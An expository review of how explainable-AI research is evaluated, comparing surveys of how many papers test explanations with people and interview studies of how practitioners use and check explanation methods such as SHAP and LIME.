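Critics of explainable AI have called for experiments with people since at least 2017, though such experiments are slow and expensive. Several groups have since surveyed published papers to find out how many test their explanations, and how. Others have asked practitioners what they use explanations for and how they check them.

### Counts of tests in published papers

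In an early survey from 2017, Miller and colleagues started with a list of 23 papers that researchers had suggested as reading for a workshop on explainable AI. They set aside one psychology review and judged 17 of the other papers to be on topic. According to their table, five of the 17 cited research on how people explain things, and one of those five based its method on that research. Fourteen of the 17 presented something to evaluate, and four of those evaluated it using data on human behaviour. Miller and colleagues had not contributed to the list, so they did not choose the papers on it to suit their argument, but they called the survey "merely illustrative".

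*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, drawn from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues found the papers by searching titles for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. Another 22% included a user study, but only about 5% of all the papers included one with experts in the relevant field.

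Fifty-eight percent of the papers included some quantitative evaluation, but most of these measured only one or two of the twelve properties that Nauta and colleagues considered important. They most often measured agreement with what people already believe, which is close to plausibility, and agreement with the model's outputs, which includes fidelity. They measured faithfulness less often, so a paper could report many quantitative results without testing whether its explanations were true of the model.

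*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 117 papers, all on counterfactuals. Of these, 36 reported user studies, but many of the studies compared counterfactuals in general with no explanation. Only 25 papers tested the particular method they proposed, and only seven compared methods with each other. Most researchers relied on intuition about what people would find helpful, such as the idea that a good counterfactual changes very few features. When Förster and colleagues tested that idea, people rated counterfactuals that changed two or three features higher than those that changed one.

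*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) gives the lowest figure for how many papers test their explanations with people, at 0.7%, or 128 of 18,254. The 18,254 papers all mentioned explainable AI or something similar in their titles or abstracts. The researchers narrowed these to 253 that also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback", and three people scored each one. Researchers had tested their explanations with people in 128 of the 253 papers and had not in 109. The other 16 were off topic.

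That figure is a minimum, because the researchers did not read the other 18,001 papers. Their search required "human", "user" or a similar term just before a word from a short list. The list did not include "study", so an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 40 doctors" would have counted as having no test. The screeners for *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) were more careful and kept abstracts that never mentioned a user study but reported results such as users' satisfaction.

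Suh and colleagues reply that even if the true share were ten times higher, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods with people. But Nauta and colleagues' figure is about 30 times higher, so the error could be more than tenfold.

The abstracts of the 253 papers suggested that people were involved, but 46% of the relevant papers had not tested their explanations with anyone. Some of these papers claimed that their method was explainable by design and needed no test. Of the 128 papers with tests, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some used only two or three experts. Many of the tests measured little more than whether participants thought the method was explainable.

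### The survey of 617 papers by a language model

For their July 2026 position paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin and Himabindu Lakkaraju, used a language model to survey papers on explainability. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. They say the papers are from 2023 and 2024, but their table also includes ICLR 2025.

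Of the 617 papers, 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% claimed a user study and 11% gave a formal definition of interpretability or explainability. The last figure probably understates how many papers did what Lipton asked, because the question was about mathematical definitions and a specific definition in words would also have satisfied him. Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves accept that a problem statement need not be purely mathematical.

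They used the model only to record what papers claimed, not to judge whether the claims were sound. To check its accuracy, they randomly chose 25 of the more than 12,000 paper-question pairs and answered the questions themselves. They agreed with the model on 22, or 88%. With such a small sample, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 70% to 96%.

High overall agreement is also weak evidence that a model identifies rare features correctly. If 11% of papers have user studies, a program that labeled every paper "no" would classify 89% of them correctly while finding no user studies. A better check would be to read a sample of the papers the model marked as having user studies and a sample of the rest. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes a more thorough procedure, in which seven language models independently repeated the classification of all 186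 claims from 50 papers, although several models could still make the same mistake.

The user-study figure at least varied little across the six conferences, from 9% to 11%. The mix of papers is a greater concern, because the position paper mainly criticises post-hoc methods, while the model classed about half the papers as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction. The percentages therefore describe interpretability research as a whole better than they describe research on post-hoc methods.

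### Why the percentages differ

| Survey | Papers counted | What counted as a test with people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 from a workshop reading list | Evaluation based on data about human behaviour | 29% |
| Keane and colleagues | 117 on counterfactuals | Any user study | 31% |
| Keane and colleagues | The same 117 | User study of the paper's own method | 21% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method | User study reported in the main text | 22% |
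| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three conferences | A claim to have run a user study | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from a general database | Certain phrases in the title or abstract, and a test in the paper | 0.7% |

Much of the difference between the 22% and the 11% could come from the choice of conferences, so the figures do not show that user studies became half as common after 2020. When Moshkovitz and colleagues put the same questions to papers from two other conferences in 2025, 19% of those at CVPR (computer vision) and 20% of those at ACL (language) claimed user studies. Nauta and colleagues had included both conferences. Neither survey covered conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

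Not every paper needs a user study. Suh and colleagues and Moshkovitz and colleagues both make an exception for purely scientific research. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard, a paper is at fault if it claims its method helps people but doesn't test whether it does. None of the surveys counted exactly those papers. The closest figure is the 46% of relevant papers that mentioned people in some way but did not test with them.

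Nauta and colleagues' survey provides the best evidence of change over time because it used the same method for every year. From 2016 to 2020, the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell and the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Researchers had therefore partly met the demand for measurement, but not the demand for tests with people. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that common measures of explanation quality did not match how well people made decisions, so quantitative evaluation does not replace user studies.

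### Who uses explanations inside organisations

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanations, and the other 30 or so described how their organisations used them. Most of those organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry, so they may have been unusually interested in explanations.

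Explanations mostly went to engineers, who used them to debug models before release. The people affected by a model's decisions rarely saw them. For example, one company produced Shapley values for lenders' credit models. Risk analysts used these to check that a model relied on the same features a person would, and loan officers could see them, but borrowers could not. An insurer wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but the method was too slow and kept picking out a few unusual drivers who influenced everyone's premium.

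Unlike borrowers, engineers can rerun the model when an explanation looks doubtful. However, organisations generally treated experts' judgement as the standard for a correct explanation. The credit company, for instance, found that LIME's explanations did not match human intuition. That comparison tests plausibility, and a faithful explanation can fail it because the model is wrong. At a company that analysed drivers' faces, a program meant to detect raised cheeks was looking at the mouth, since people raise their cheeks when they smile. An explanation that highlighted the mouth would have seemed wrong to an expert but would have been faithful to the model.

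Some uses of interpretability had little to do with checking the model. In 22 interviews for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), practitioners described using interpretability to build trust between colleagues as well as trust in models. One of Bhatt and colleagues' interviewees thought senior managers had strongly promoted explainability and that it had become a formality in some organisations.

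Use has grown since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews research showing that, since 2023, practitioners have increasingly adapted the output of SHAP and LIME to their audiences' needs. But many remain dissatisfied. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts on language technology. All had used SHAP, LIME or both, but only four said their methods met their goals.

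### Helpful explanations that users could not check

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Of the 34 whose answers they analysed, 24 were academics and six worked in industry. Fifteen (44.1%) had not known how to check an explanation's quality, and 26 (76.5%) said that explanations had helped them at least moderately. At least seven people must therefore have found explanations helpful without knowing how to check their quality.

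These answers are compatible if people used explanations as hints. An engineer can suspect a fault because of an explanation and then confirm it by changing the data, without establishing that the explanation was faithful. But 20 of the 34 wanted to understand patterns in their data, and 20 wanted to increase trust. A false explanation used for either purpose could do harm without anyone noticing.

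The practitioners' checks on explanations were often weak. Fifteen compared explanations with expert knowledge, 12 used a quantitative measure and four ran a user study. Eight did not check correctness, and five of those eight assumed an explanation was right because it matched their expectations. When choosing a method, 18 people considered its ease of use or documentation, 16 its popularity, and only 10 whether rigorous research supported it.

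Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part. They also point out that data scientists can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand, as Kaur and colleagues had found. Both problems would make the 76.5% too high. Even a random sample of 34 people would give either figure a margin of error of around 15 percentage points.

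The analysis left out nine respondents who used only interpretable models, because the questions about post-hoc methods did not apply to them. Seven of the nine said their models had helped significantly, compared with 15 of the 34. That fits Rudin's view, but people who choose to work only with interpretable models are not neutral judges of them.

People in industry also find explanations hard to check. The data scientists who told Krishna and colleagues about conflicting explanations all worked for American technology and finance companies. *ExCritique* (2026) reports interviews with nine people from industry and universities. All nine said that automated scores were becoming a popular way to judge explanations, but they found it hard to interpret the scores or to tell whether they reflected an explanation's real quality. An associate professor compared automated scores with human judgements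 on a small part of the data, which gives some idea of how far to trust the scores.

### Whether methods can come before theory

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field should have decided what its methods were for before developing them. One objection they consider is that existing methods may be so flawed that it would be better to discard them than to build a theory on them. They answer that by foundations they mean clear goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about current ones. Another objection is that new methods can help people now, while theory may take years. They expect good principles to bring larger gains in the end, but their surveys cannot establish this.

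The harder objection is that deep learning's methods also came before its theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that explanation research has no measure of progress as clear as accuracy. By their own count, 74% of the papers compared their work with existing methods, so the problem is conflicting tests rather than a lack of testing. The randomization and occlusion tests of saliency maps, for example, conflicted.

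Some of the field's theory grew out of flawed methods. Researchers worked out what Shapley values can and cannot show because SHAP was already widely used. This is a reason to work on methods and foundations together, and Moshkovitz and colleagues do not ask anyone to stop developing methods. They want each paper to define its goal precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness, describe a real use, and try the method with people in that setting. They accept that perhaps no single paper will do all five, and they ask reviewers to treat work on definitions and evaluation as a contribution in its own right.
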